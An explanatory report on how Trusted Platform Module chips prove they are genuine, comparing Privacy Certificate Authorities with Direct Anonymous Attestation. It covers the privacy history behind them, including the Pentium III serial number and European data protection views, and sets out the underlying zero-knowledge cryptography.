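# Privacy Certificate Authorities, Direct Anonymous Attestation and the Identity of Verified Chips

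## How a security chip proves it is genuine

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip in a computer that holds cryptographic keys and signs statements, called attestations, about the computer's state. An attestation is useful to its recipient only if a real chip signed it, because a program that imitates a TPM could produce the same statement. A chip can prove it is genuine by identifying itself, by presenting a pseudonym certified by a trusted privacy certificate authority (Privacy CA), or by using Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), a signature scheme that lets a chip prove it belongs to the group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is.

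The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), a non-profit industry consortium, publishes the TPM specifications. It formed in spring 2003 and adopted the specifications of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had founded. TPMs have long been common. *Privacy Concerns of TPM 2.0* (Loutfi and Jøsang, 2016) gave a figure of one billion devices.

### What an attestation contains

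A bank cannot inspect a distant computer, and a computer running malicious software can report that it is clean. The TPM helps by keeping a record of software as it loads. When the computer starts, a small piece of fixed code computes a hash of the next program, which is a short value that changes if any part of the program changes. The code stores this hash in the TPM and only then lets the program run. That program measures the next one in the same way, and the chain continues up to the operating system.

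The digests go into registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend them, by the rule

new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement),

where ‖ joins the two end to end. A program that has already loaded therefore cannot remove the trace of its own loading until the computer restarts. The principle, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), is that a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, but may not lie about it.

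Attestation takes one exchange. The verifier, the party that wants assurance, asks for the register values and sends a nonce, a fresh random number that stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The TPM signs both. Software on the host, the computer that contains the TPM, adds a log of everything that loaded and the certificates that vouch for the TPM. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log, compares them with the signed ones, and checks the signature and certificates. It then decides whether the software in the log is acceptable.

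The proof depends on the chip's signature. Brickell and Li, two Intel engineers, explain in *Enhanced Privacy ID* (2009) that an attacker can easily forge a list of measurements but cannot sign it without a key from a genuine chip. So the scheme needs one more party, usually the chip's manufacturer, to certify which keys belong to genuine chips.

The host is a weak point because it carries every message between the TPM and the outside world. Good cryptography can stop malicious software on the host from producing an attestation without the TPM, but it can't stop that software from destroying the user's privacy. IBM's Jan Camenisch, one of the inventors of DAA, observes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (2007) that a corrupted host can always add an identifier to whatever the TPM sends.

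### Signatures, certificates and zero-knowledge proofs

A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A certificate is a third party's signed statement about a public key. The manufacturer's certificate for a TPM lists the chip's maker, model, version and public key. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer can then accept a chip it has not encountered before.

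A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret without revealing anything about it. Camenisch starts his account of DAA with the simplest example, Schnorr's identification protocol. The protocol uses a group of prime order q with a generator g, chosen so that it is infeasible to compute the exponent from a power of g. The prover's secret is x and the public key is y = g^x.

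1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge c.
3. The prover answers with s = r − cx (mod q).
4. The verifier accepts if t = g^s · y^c.

An honest prover always passes, since g^(r−cx) · g^(cx) = g^r. A cheating prover who does not know x can prepare an answer to only one guessed challenge, because anyone who could answer two challenges c and c′ for the same t could compute x from s − s′ = (c′ − c)x. With a k-bit challenge, the cheating prover therefore succeeds with probability 2^(−k). Eight rounds of ten-bit challenges, which Camenisch considers reasonable, reduce this to 2^(−80). The verifier learns nothing about x from an honest run, because it could have produced an identical-looking record alone by choosing s and c at random and computing t from them. If a hash of t and a message replaces the verifier's challenge, the proof becomes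 a signature on that message.

Schnorr's protocol keeps the secret key x hidden, but it reveals the public key y, which a verifier will recognise if it sees it again. Anonymity requires a stronger proof, in which the chip shows that it holds a certified key without revealing the key or the certificate.

### One key for each chip, or one key for all

Each TPM has an endorsement key (EK), a lasting key pair unique to that chip, which the manufacturer normally creates and certifies. A chip could prove it is genuine by using this key and showing its certificate, but every verifier would then see the same key. Brickell and Li accept that certifying a separate key for each device is secure as long as the device protects its private key, and that manufacturers can issue as many certificates as they like. Their concession doesn't cover privacy. Two attestations are linkable if someone can tell that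 they came from the same chip, even without knowing which chip it is. With a lasting key, all of a chip's attestations are linkable, across every shop, bank and website that receives one. In a 2008 paper for the *Research Workshop on Challenges for Trusted Computing* at ETISS, a European summer school on trusted computing, Balfe and colleagues compare the endorsement key to a "super-cookie".

The opposite design removes this problem. The manufacturer generates one key pair and puts the same private key into every chip, so verifiers cannot tell the chips apart by their signatures. But Camenisch notes that once somebody extracts the key from a single chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real TPMs from fake ones. The manufacturer cannot fix this by withdrawing the key, because that would also disqualify every genuine chip.

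The chance that someone extracts the shared key also rises as more chips are sold. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting the key from any given chip. Across a million chips, the chance of at least one extraction is about 63 per cent, and across ten million it is above 99.99 per cent. If each chip had its own key, an extraction would compromise only that chip, and verifiers could refuse it alone. *Privacy at the Next Level*, a book chapter on Intel's anonymous attestation technology, calls the shared-key failure by its industry name, "break-once-run-everywhere", and adds that many mobile products on the market relied on shared credentials anyway.

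A workable scheme therefore has to give each chip its own secret, so that verifiers can exclude a compromised chip, without letting them use that secret to track an honest one. The TCG first separated the key that identifies the chip from the key that signs. A TPM can create any number of attestation identity keys (AIKs), replaceable keys that sign attestations in place of the endorsement key. (TPM 2.0, the current generation of the standard, calls them attestation keys, or AKs.) An AIK never leaves its chip and signs only data that originates inside the TPM, such as the register values. If an owner uses a different AIK with each verifier, the verifiers have no common key for matching their records.

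In TPM 1.2 the endorsement key decrypts but does not sign, so a chip can prove that it holds the key by decrypting a message encrypted to that key. But a newly created AIK has no manufacturer's certificate, and software imitating a TPM can create keys too. The Privacy CA and DAA are two ways to establish that an AIK is held in a genuine chip without disclosing which one.

### The Pentium III serial number

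Intel, a founder of the TCPA, had seen how the public reacted to a plain hardware identifier. In January 1999 it announced that every Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number, fixed at manufacture, which software could read with one instruction. A bank could check the number alongside a customer's password, a software company could tie a copy of its program to one machine, and a corporate IT department could keep track of its computers. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* summarizes Intel's plans for that year and describes the number as part of "establishing identity for the platform", with further security features to follow.

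Privacy groups worried that any website might collect the number and compare it with others. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* quotes the group's Barry Steinhardt calling it "the computer equivalent of Social Security numbers". Junkbusters, a technology lobby group, led a boycott with Privacy International and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Intel had first offered users a program to switch the number off, and then said it would be off by default. According to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), this did not satisfy Junkbusters, whose president objected that PC makers, not Intel, controlled the setting. The switch was also technically flawed, because a program that started before Intel's utility could read the number and save it for later.

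Cryptographers also complained that the processor gave out its number without proving it, so a forger could alter the software that asked for the number and make it return any other. In *Intel's Processor ID*, Schneier predicted that people engaged in illicit activity would get round the system while ordinary users lost their privacy. The endorsement key avoids the forgery problem because a chip must use the private key to pass the test, but the privacy objection applies to both the key and the processor number.

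Intel dropped the number from its next processor in 2000, and accounts of its reasons differ. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) reports that a spokesman denied that pressure from privacy groups was the cause, though he conceded "an element of negativity". Microsoft told the same outlet that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. *Privacy at the Next Level* attributes the decision to the public's concerns. The most plausible account comes from an unnamed Intel source quoted in McCullagh's *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (2000), who said that the gains from the planned security features did not outweigh the bad reputation they would bring. Hardly anyone used the number, so Intel had little reason to endure a boycott over it.

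The spokesman who confirmed the decision said the TCPA's technologies were better suited to the purpose. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the European Union's advisory body on data protection, also connected the Pentium III identifier with these technologies. Its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) describes the identifier as a setback from which researchers had "learned their lesson", turning to cryptographic designs that protect personal data. The Working Party was an outside observer, but it had met TCG representatives several times during 2003 and noted that version 1.2 of the specification adopted several of its suggestions.

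The owner of a TPM can disable the chip, which stops it from disclosing its endorsement key or any AIK. The owner can also require authorisation before the chip releases even the public half of the endorsement key. *Design Goals of the Trusted Platform Module*, a chapter from a practical guide to the technology, lists as one goal identifying the user and system securely "without encountering privacy concerns".

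### Identifiable, pseudonymous and anonymous chips

According to the TCG's overview, a verifier may want to know which TPM signed a message, or only that "some TPM" did. An attestation is identifiable if the verifier learns which chip signed, and anonymous if the verifier learns only that some genuine chip signed. A useful middle case is a pseudonymous attestation, from which the verifier learns only that the same unnamed chip signed before.

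Brickell and Li instead distinguish two properties. A proof has anonymity if nobody can extract the signer's identity from it, and unlinkability if nobody can tell whether two proofs came from the same device. As this report uses the terms, an anonymous attestation has both properties, while a pseudonymous one has only the first. The Working Party took a similarly strict view and did not speak of anonymity where someone could build a profile of a user.

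| What the verifier can do | Identifiable | Pseudonymous | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a genuine chip from an imitation, if no key has leaked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise a chip that has signed before | Yes | Yes, while the chip keeps its pseudonym | No |
| Count the different chips that have signed | Yes | Only if each chip is limited to one pseudonym | No |
| Match its records with another verifier's | Yes | Only if the chip showed both the same pseudonym | No |
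| Look the chip up in sales or ownership records | Yes | No | No |

Because a TPM can create any number of AIKs, a hundred AIKs may come from a hundred chips or from one. Brickell and Li give the example of a server that is supposed to issue one key to each device. If the devices' proofs are unlinkable, an attacker with a single extracted private key can collect as many keys from the server as he likes. If the server later finds one of these keys in circulation, it can revoke that key but cannot find the rest.

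Even an identifiable attestation identifies only a chip. To link the chip to a person or an organisation, the verifier needs another record, such as a sale or a registration. Each degree describes what the verifier learns from the attestation, but other parties may know more. For example, an authority that certifies pseudonyms may be able to link each one to its chip.

The choice of design depends on who should be able to tell which chip signed, and on what is lost when nobody can. The Trusted Computing Group's answer now depends on the kind of machine. Its *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024), a draft for public review, advises against letting a certified endorsement key sign on PCs and phones, which have a human user. It permits this on servers, routers and printers, where it ranks unique identification above privacy. This division assumes that an organisation running servers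 has little to hide from whoever checks them. That may be untrue of a state if foreign inspectors verify its AI chips under an international agreement.

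## The case for a trusted authority that certifies pseudonyms

The Trusted Computing Group first protected the chip's identity by putting a third party, called a Privacy CA, between the chip and the verifier. The Privacy CA checks that a TPM's endorsement key belongs to a genuine chip, and then certifies an AIK without naming the chip. The verifier relies on the CA's signature and never sees the endorsement key. This requires only ordinary public-key cryptography, but both the chip's owner and the verifier have to trust the CA.

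### How the authority certifies an AIK

The authority needs to know that the AIK is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. Because the endorsement key cannot sign in TPM 1.2, the authority accepts requests from anyone and encrypts each reply so that only the right chip can decrypt it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003) describes the chip's part in this exchange, and *Advances on PrivacyCAs*, a 2008 ETISS workshop paper by Pirker, Toegl and colleagues, describes the rest.

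1. The TPM's owner chooses an authority and authorises the command TPM_MakeIdentity. The TPM creates a new 2048-bit RSA key pair, the AIK, and keeps the private half.
2. The host assembles a request that contains the public half of the AIK, the endorsement certificate and a platform certificate, in which the computer's maker vouches that the machine contains a properly certified TPM. It encrypts the request with the authority's public key.
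3. The authority decrypts the request and checks the certificates. If they are in order, it signs a certificate for the AIK.
4. The authority encrypts this certificate with a fresh session key, encrypts the session key with the TPM's public endorsement key, and sends both to the host.
5. The owner authorises a second command, TPM_ActivateIdentity. The TPM decrypts the session key with its private endorsement key, checks that the reply concerns an AIK it holds, and releases the session key. The host can now decrypt the certificate.
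6. When a verifier asks for an attestation, the TPM signs its register values with the AIK, and the host sends the AIK certificate along with them. The endorsement certificate is not part of the message.

The fifth step defeats two kinds of cheating. Someone who has copied another chip's endorsement certificate can send a request but cannot decrypt the reply. The owner of a genuine TPM might instead request a certificate for a key made in software, but the chip will not release the session key because it does not hold the matching AIK.

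In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004), Camenisch describes the third step slightly differently. His authority has a list of the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs and checks each key it receives against that list. The effect is the same, provided that manufacturers supply the list.

TPM 2.0 keeps the same structure but uses different commands. The chip creates its attestation key with TPM2_Create, a general command for making keys. The authority uses TPM2_MakeCredential, or the same calculation in ordinary software, to encrypt a secret to the endorsement key. It binds the secret to the attestation key's name, which is a hash of the key's public half and attributes, including whether the key can leave the chip. TPM2_ActivateCredential releases the secret only if the chip holds a key with that name, and the secret then unlocks the certificate.

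An AIK certificate gives the make and model of the TPM and of the computer, but leaves out the endorsement key. The parties therefore learn different things:

| Party | Endorsement key | AIK | Which AIK belongs to which endorsement key | Make and model | Software on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Privacy CA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifier | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
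| Two verifiers who compare records | No | Yes, and they can match a chip only if it showed both the same AIK | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verifier who obtains the authority's records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The make and model reveal little about which machine is being used when millions of identical laptops exist, but if there are only a few dozen machines of that type, a verifier can narrow down the candidates considerably without the authority's help. The certificate also carries a label that the client chooses, and the issuer may add other information. If either includes a person's name, the AIK no longer works well as a pseudonym.

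### How the authority excludes a rogue chip

A rogue chip is one whose secret key somebody has extracted, so that software can imitate the chip. Camenisch gives the authority two ways to deal with rogue chips. If an extracted endorsement key turns up in circulation, the authority can compute the public key from the private one and remove it from the list of valid keys, so that nobody can obtain another certificate with that key. If the authority receives a great many requests under one endorsement key, it may conclude that several parties are using copies and refuse to serve them.

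The first method works only after an extracted key has been discovered, so only the count can catch an attacker who keeps the key secret. The count limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the authority allows each endorsement key fifty certificates a day. An attacker with one extracted key can then pose as fifty different chips every day undetected, while an honest owner who wants a new AIK for each of sixty transactions in a day is refused. A lower threshold catches more attackers, but it also penalises the owners who change AIKs most often to protect their privacy. Camenisch leaves the threshold to each authority's risk-management policy.

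Balfe and colleagues, in their paper for the ETISS workshop, call the counting method naive. Authorities might set different thresholds, and those with low ones would wrongly exclude many chips. An authority that finds a rogue chip must tell all the others, or the attacker can apply elsewhere. No system for sharing this information existed in 2008. An authority that wrongly declared a chip rogue might also face legal claims, so it might prefer to keep its suspicions to itself.

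Another weakness of the count is that a sender does not prove it holds the endorsement key until the decryption in the fifth step. Anybody with a copy of a chip's endorsement certificate could send requests in the chip's name until the authority refused to serve that chip. An authority can prevent this by making the sender decrypt a challenge first and counting only the requests that pass. The Trusted Computing Group included such a challenge in the procedure for issuing DAA credentials, to stop impostors from flooding the issuer with requests.

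Removing an endorsement key from the list also does not revoke the AIK certificates that the authority has already issued. Balfe and colleagues point out that the authority must revoke all of these too, and that other authorities must revoke any certificates they issued on the basis of those AIKs. To do so, the authority needs a record of which AIKs it certified for which endorsement key, the same record that could expose an honest owner. Certificates that expire after a few days would ease this conflict, because the authority could delete each entry once the certificate had expired, but they would have to be requested more often.

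### Why an owner or a verifier might want one

A Privacy CA leaves the verifier with very little to do. The verifier checks an AIK certificate like any other certificate, using software that was already widespread when the Trusted Computing Group wrote its specifications. It doesn't need a list of compromised chips, a policy on how often a chip may appear, or any knowledge of how each manufacturer certifies its products, because the authority handles these matters once for all verifiers.

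The owner gets strong privacy against verifiers. If the chip uses a new AIK for every transaction, even a verifier that has seen the chip before cannot recognise it. The host can store any number of AIKs in encrypted form on an ordinary disk. The owner also chooses which authority to trust. The Trusted Computing Group's specification requires the owner to name the authority in advance and to authorise both the creation of an AIK and the activation of its certificate. No other authority can use the request. An owner can also create an AIK that no authority can certify.

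Some governments may regard the authority's ability to identify a chip as an advantage. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Software Stack Specification (TSS) 1.2 FAQ*, regulations in some countries call for a way to lift anonymity after misuse. The group therefore extended DAA in its software so that the parties can designate a third party who can later identify the TPM. A Privacy CA that keeps its records can identify a TPM without such an extension.

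The case for this design is strongest inside a single organisation. A company that owns all its computers already knows which chips it has, so its employees lose little privacy if the company also runs the authority, and outside verifiers still see only AIKs. Balfe and colleagues were generally pessimistic about the certificates that trusted computing required, but they thought a company could set up such a system fairly easily because most of the problems disappear in a closed environment.

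### The objections

Outside a single organisation, the most serious problem is that the authority can undo the privacy it provides. A verifier that colludes with the authority, or obtains its records some other way, can tell exactly which TPM signed. A thief who copies the records today can also identify the chips behind attestations made years ago, if verifiers kept those attestations. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledged that owners can decide whether to disclose the connection between the endorsement key and an AIK, but afterwards can only trust the authority to follow an acceptable privacy policy.

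A corrupt or compromised authority also exposes the verifier, because it could certify keys that are not in a TPM and the verifier could not tell them from real AIKs. The authority could create any number of imaginary chips this way. This is worse than the extraction of a single endorsement key, where the request count at least sets a limit.

Pirker and colleagues tried to reduce how much clients have to trust the authority. They built a Privacy CA with open source code and as little supporting software as possible, and had it attest to its own software and privacy policy so that a client could check both before sending a request. This helps against an operator who quietly changes the software, but is less useful against one who records the traffic before it reaches the software or who breaks into the hardware. The client also still needs another reason to trust the authority's own chip.

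A certification authority normally keeps its signing key offline, where an attacker on the network cannot reach it. Camenisch objects that a Privacy CA must be just as secure while staying online all the time, because it takes part in every transaction for which an owner wants a fresh AIK. The load could also be large. If a hundred million chips each requested ten certificates a day, the authority would have to issue about 11,600 every second. Pirker and colleagues wrote in 2008 that manufacturers had already shipped hundreds of millions of TPMs and that existing services could not cope with such numbers.

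This objection seems weaker than the previous two. An owner can collect a stock of certificates in advance, or reuse one AIK with the same verifier and accept that the verifier will recognise it. Either choice reduces the authority's work and lets transactions continue while the authority is offline. But a rogue chip with a stock of certificates takes longer to exclude, and requesting many certificates at once looks suspicious to an authority that counts requests.

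Camenisch considered the trust relationships a more severe drawback than availability, because it was not clear who would provide the service. The authority would have to pay for a secure, permanently available operation and accept some liability for its mistakes, while the benefits would go to owners, who gained privacy, and verifiers, who gained assurance. Balfe and colleagues could not see what business model would support a commercial Privacy CA. They also found that the authorities in the system relied on one another without clear rules on liability. To their knowledge, nobody had yet written the policy documents in which a certification authority normally limits its liability.

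A commercial authority in 2008 would also have had little evidence to check. Balfe and colleagues reported that only Infineon's TPMs came with endorsement certificates, and that they knew of no platform with a platform certificate. Manufacturers had failed to supply the evidence, and DAA did not avoid this problem, because a DAA issuer also has to establish that a chip is genuine before giving it a credential. The lack of a business model is likewise less of a problem for a manufacturer that funds the service from its product sales, as some later did, than for an independent authority open to everyone.

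### Whether DAA offers more privacy

DAA removes the authority from each transaction. The chip obtains a credential from an issuer once, then proves directly to verifiers that it has one. The issuer cannot recognise the chip in these proofs, so collusion between issuer and verifier should reveal nothing. Camenisch, one of DAA's inventors, nevertheless argued in 2004 that it was inferior to the Privacy CA in one respect.

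His argument is about who counts requests. Without a Privacy CA, the verifier has to count them, so it must be able to recognise a returning chip. DAA allows this through a pseudonym that the chip computes from its secret key and a base. If the base comes from the verifier's name, the chip shows the same pseudonym on every visit. The verifier can then spot a pseudonym that appears suspiciously often, but it can also link all the visits of every honest chip. With a Privacy CA, the authority counts the requests, each of which already comes with an endorsement key, and the verifier sees a different AIK each time.

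Camenisch's comparison holds only if the verifier fixes the base in order to count a chip's visits. If the chip chooses a random base for each signature, the verifier cannot link its visits, and DAA protects the owner from the verifier as well as a Privacy CA does. But the verifier can then no longer count visits, and can exclude only those rogue chips whose extracted keys are known. A Privacy CA protects an owner better against a curious verifier that insists on counting and acts alone, but DAA is better if the certifying authority helps the verifier.

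To get both kinds of protection, Camenisch proposed separating the counting of requests from the service. The chip first uses DAA with a fixed base to identify itself, by pseudonym only, to a party that counts its requests. If the chip has not made too many requests, this party issues a certificate that is good for one use with one verifier. The chip then presents the certificate to the verifier with a DAA proof under a random base. The cryptography ensures that nobody can link a certificate's issue to its use. It also ties the certificate to the chip through a secret value common to both credentials, so the owner cannot pass the certificate on.

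Camenisch calls the counting party a Privacy CA, but it learns much less than the original Privacy CA did. It never sees an endorsement key and cannot tell where the chip uses its certificates. The verifier can take this role with no loss of privacy. The proposal required no change to the part of DAA that runs inside the TPM, so it would have worked with version 1.2 chips. However, it would have brought back an online step before each use of the service, one of the burdens that DAA had removed.

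Camenisch's later work does not retract the argument. In 2007 he described DAA as a better solution than the Privacy CA, and left each verifier to decide, based on its risk policy, whether a chip could choose a random base. The 2004 paper shows what an honest user loses under a strict policy.

### The European data protection authorities and version 1.2

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party considered both methods in WP 86, which it adopted on 23 January 2004 as a working document, though writers sometimes call it an opinion. It made only general observations because nobody yet knew how companies would use the specifications. Its Internet Task Force had met with the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 to discuss technical and legal aspects.

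The Working Party understood that the Privacy CA was meant to limit the spread of identifiers and so make it harder for third parties to profile users. But it could foresee a single trusted third party controlling huge amounts of authentication information, and it warned, "Concentration of data always involves additional risks." It asked who this third party would be and what safeguards would apply, and added that an authority established in Europe would have to obey European data protection law. These were a regulator's versions of the objections about collusion and the missing provider.

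The Working Party also rejected the claim, made publicly by some member companies, that individuals could freely choose whether to accept the system, because in a company the employer owns the TPM and the employee only uses it. Version 1.2 let an owner delegate some decisions to users, but the owner kept ultimate control. An employee in this position would have no say over which Privacy CA learned the connection between the computer's endorsement key and its AIKs.

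The Working Party welcomed DAA as an improvement because it allowed a chip to establish an AIK without presenting its endorsement key. It noted, however, that applications, not users, would choose between DAA and the trusted third party, so a user could not count on having DAA. It also found it hard to judge how DAA would work because there was little practical experience with zero-knowledge systems. The Working Party asked the group to promote random identifiers as the first choice, and to keep any name that a service needed in use for as short a time as possible. This advice addresses the weakness Camenisch described later that year, that a fixed base produces a lasting pseudonym.

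The Trusted Computing Group answered quickly, in its *Reply to the European Article 29 Working Group report* (2004), dated 6 February. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2004) noted that it was short and contained little new information.

By then the group had already announced version 1.2, at the RSA Conference in Amsterdam on 5 November 2003, according to Network Computing's *Security spec gets an upgrade, broader backing*. The criticism in WP 86 therefore cannot have caused the addition of DAA, although the meetings earlier in 2003 may have influenced it. The Working Party did not say whether DAA was one of its suggestions that the group had adopted.

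The Trusted Computing Group added DAA as an option in version 1.2 and kept the Privacy CA, although a common account says that DAA replaced it. The group's October 2003 specification contains the commands for both, and the Working Party observed a few months later that applications could still use either. In August 2007, the group still wrote in its overview that a TPM obtains an AIK "using either the Privacy CA or via a trusted attestation protocol".

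The two methods can also be combined. A chip can sign an AIK using DAA, then use that AIK to sign its register values, as it would with an AIK certified by a Privacy CA. The Trusted Computing Group also provided for DAA to replace the endorsement key in TPM_ActivateIdentity, so that an authority could deliver an AIK certificate to a genuine chip without learning which chip it was.

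## The case for anonymous proof without a trusted authority

A Privacy CA knows which chip is behind each pseudonym, and owners have to trust it not to tell. Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of HP designed DAA so that no outside party knows this. An issuer checks a chip's endorsement key once, gives the chip a credential, and takes no further part, so the chip can keep signing even if the issuer goes out of business. If the issuer's records are later stolen or given to a verifier, they should not match any signature the chip makes.

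The issuer also does far less work. If it gave one credential to each of a hundred million chips over a year, it would issue about three a second, while a Privacy CA might have to issue thousands a second.

The verifier must be sure that the issuer approved the chip, but the issuer must be unable to recognise its own approval. DAA meets both requirements by having the issuer sign a number it never sees and having the chip prove that it holds such a signature without showing the signature.

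### One answer for two equations

In Schnorr's protocol, a prover shows that it knows the exponent x in y = g^x. In DAA, the prover must also show that the same secret exponent appears in two equations, so it uses one random number r and gives one answer for both. The DAA specifications write this answer with a plus sign, as s = r + cx, so the verifier's check becomes g^s = t · y^c.

For example, in arithmetic modulo 23, the powers of 2 and the powers of 3 both repeat every 11 steps. If the secret is x = 3, the two public values are 2^3 = 8 and 3^3 = 27, which reduces to 4.

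1. The prover picks r = 7 and sends 2^7 = 13 and 3^7 = 2.
2. The verifier sends the challenge c = 4.
3. The prover answers s = 7 + 4·3 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks the first equation (2^8 = 3, and 13·8^4 = 3) and the second (3^8 = 6, and 2·4^4 = 6).

If the two public values had different exponents, a single answer could pass both checks for at most one of the possible challenges. In DAA, one check uses the chip's credential and the other uses its pseudonym. A single answer that passes both proves that the chip computed the pseudonym from the secret the issuer signed, so a chip cannot avoid recognition by inventing a pseudonym.

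One equation can also contain several secrets, with a random number and an answer for each. DAA credentials use arithmetic modulo a number n whose factors only the issuer knows, so the chip doesn't know after how many steps the powers repeat and cannot reduce its answers as in the example. Camenisch has the chip choose random numbers about 80 bits longer than the values they must hide. This also lets the verifier check the length of each answer to confirm that the secret is not too long, as the credential requires.

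### A signature on a number the issuer never sees

It is possible to prove possession of any kind of signature without showing it, but the proof is usually inefficient. DAA uses a scheme by Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya that makes such proofs practical. The issuer multiplies two large secret primes to get n, then publishes n with four other numbers, Z, S, R₀ and R₁. The TPM has a secret f, which it splits into two 104-bit halves, f₀ and f₁, so that the issuer can work with smaller primes. In TPM 1.2, a credential consists of three numbers, A, e and v, that satisfy

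Z ≡ A^e · R₀^f₀ · R₁^f₁ · S^v (mod n),

where e is a prime. Anyone who has all the numbers can check this equation. To create a credential for a given f, however, someone has to take an e-th root modulo n, which is infeasible without the factors of n.

The issuer could do this easily if it knew f, but the TPM sends only a commitment,

U = R₀^f₀ · R₁^f₁ · S^v′ mod n,

in which the random number v′ hides the two halves of f. The issuer chooses e and another random number v″, and computes

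A = (Z / (U · S^v″))^(1/e) mod n.

Raising both sides to the power e gives the credential equation, with v = v′ + v″. The issuer has signed f without learning f or v.

### Join, Sign and Verify

A chip obtains its credential through the Join protocol, in which the host passes messages between the TPM and the issuer.

1. The TPM derives f from an internal secret, the issuer's long-term public key and a counter. It sends the commitment U and a pseudonym N_I = ζ_I^f mod Γ, where Γ is a large prime and the base ζ_I comes from the issuer's name.
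2. The issuer encrypts a random number with the TPM's public endorsement key. The TPM decrypts it and returns a hash of this number and U, which shows that U came from the chip with that endorsement key.
3. The TPM proves that it knows f₀, f₁ and v′, and that U and N_I contain the same f.
4. The issuer compares N_I with the secrets of known rogue chips and with the chip's earlier requests. If it is satisfied, it sends A, e and v″.
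5. The issuer proves to the host that it computed A correctly. Otherwise it could give A a hidden mark and recognise the chip later.
6. The host stores A and e, and the TPM stores f₀, f₁ and v.

The issuer now knows the endorsement key, the pseudonym N_I, and the numbers A and e. Since A and e belong to only one chip, the chip must hide both when it signs, which it does in the Sign protocol.

1. The host obtains a base ζ, either by choosing it at random or by hashing the verifier's basename. The TPM computes the pseudonym N_V = ζ^f mod Γ.
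2. The host picks a random number w and computes A′ = A · S^(−w). The numbers A′, e and v + ew also satisfy the credential equation, because the added powers of S cancel. A′ looks random, so the host can show it to the verifier.
3. The TPM picks random numbers to hide f₀, f₁ and v, and computes its part of the proof's opening values. The host multiplies in its own part, which covers e and w.
4. The host hashes these values with A′, N_V and the verifier's nonce. The TPM hashes the result again with a nonce of its own and the message, which gives the challenge c.
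5. The TPM computes its answers for f₀, f₁ and v. The host adds an answer for e, adjusts the one for v to account for w, and sends everything to the verifier.

The message can be an AIK that the TPM has created or any text that the host supplies. The TPM includes a bit in the hash to distinguish the two, so the host cannot pass off a key made in software as an AIK.

In the Verify step, the verifier recomputes the opening values from the answers and checks that they hash to c. It also checks the length of the answers and, if the chip used a basename, recomputes the base. It then compares N_V with the pseudonyms that known rogue chips would produce. The verifier needs the issuer's public key but does not have to contact the issuer. With the key sizes that Camenisch suggests, a signature is about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 256 bytes for an ordinary 2048-bit RSA signature.

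### Why the host does part of the work

A TPM is a small, slow chip, so the designers gave it only the calculations that prevent forgery. The host does the calculations that only protect privacy. This division doesn't weaken the owner's privacy, because a corrupt host could reveal the chip's identity anyway. A corrupt host still cannot sign without the TPM, because the host's values A and e are useless without the TPM's secret f. If the owner removes the malicious software, later signatures are anonymous again.

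The division also makes DAA easy to extend, because only the TPM's part is fixed in hardware. An issuer can add attributes such as an expiry date to a credential, and the host can reveal some of them while hiding others. Camenisch gives the example of an IT department that records the endorsement keys of its new laptops along with each user's access rights. The user runs Join once and receives credentials for the company's network or accounting database. Attackers cannot steal these credentials by phishing, and employees cannot lend them out, because they work only with the TPM in the laptop.

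The security proof for Join assumes that the issuer handles chips one at a time, or at most in small batches of perhaps 20 to 30. The designers knew how to remove this restriction, but doing so would have required substantially more code in the TPM.

### What the security of DAA assumes

Protection against forged credentials relies on the strong RSA assumption, which is that, given n and a random number u, it is infeasible to find any e greater than 1 and any v such that v^e ≡ u (mod n). The assumption is called "strong" because the attacker may choose e.

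Anonymity relies on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption that someone who sees g, g^a and g^b cannot tell g^(ab) from a random element of the group. Suppose a chip signs under two bases, ζ₁ and ζ₂, where ζ₂ = ζ₁^b for some unknown b. Its pseudonyms are ζ₁^f and ζ₂^f, and the second equals ζ₁^(bf). To link them, a verifier would have to recognise ζ₁^(bf) after seeing ζ₁, ζ₁^b and ζ₁^f, which the assumption rules out. The proofs also treat the hash function as if it returned truly random values, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

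The anonymity may therefore be temporary. Anyone who learns to compute discrete logarithms in this group, for instance with a large quantum computer, could recover f from the pseudonym in each stored signature. They could then link a chip's old signatures and, with the issuer's records of N_I, identify the chip. Replacing the issuer's keys before such an attack becomes possible would not protect signatures that verifiers have already stored.

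### A group signature that nobody can open

DAA is a type of group signature, a scheme in which any member can sign on behalf of the group and a verifier learns only that some member did. In an ordinary group signature, a manager can "open" a signature to find out who made it. Camenisch describes DAA as a group signature without this ability, but with a way to detect rogue members.

If the issuer could open signatures to identify the signer, it would have the same power over chips as a Privacy CA. Because it cannot, no court, regulator or thief can obtain a signer's identity from the issuer, but nobody can trace a genuine chip whose owner misuses its anonymity either. A verifier can still refuse a pseudonym it distrusts or reject a chip whose secret has become known.

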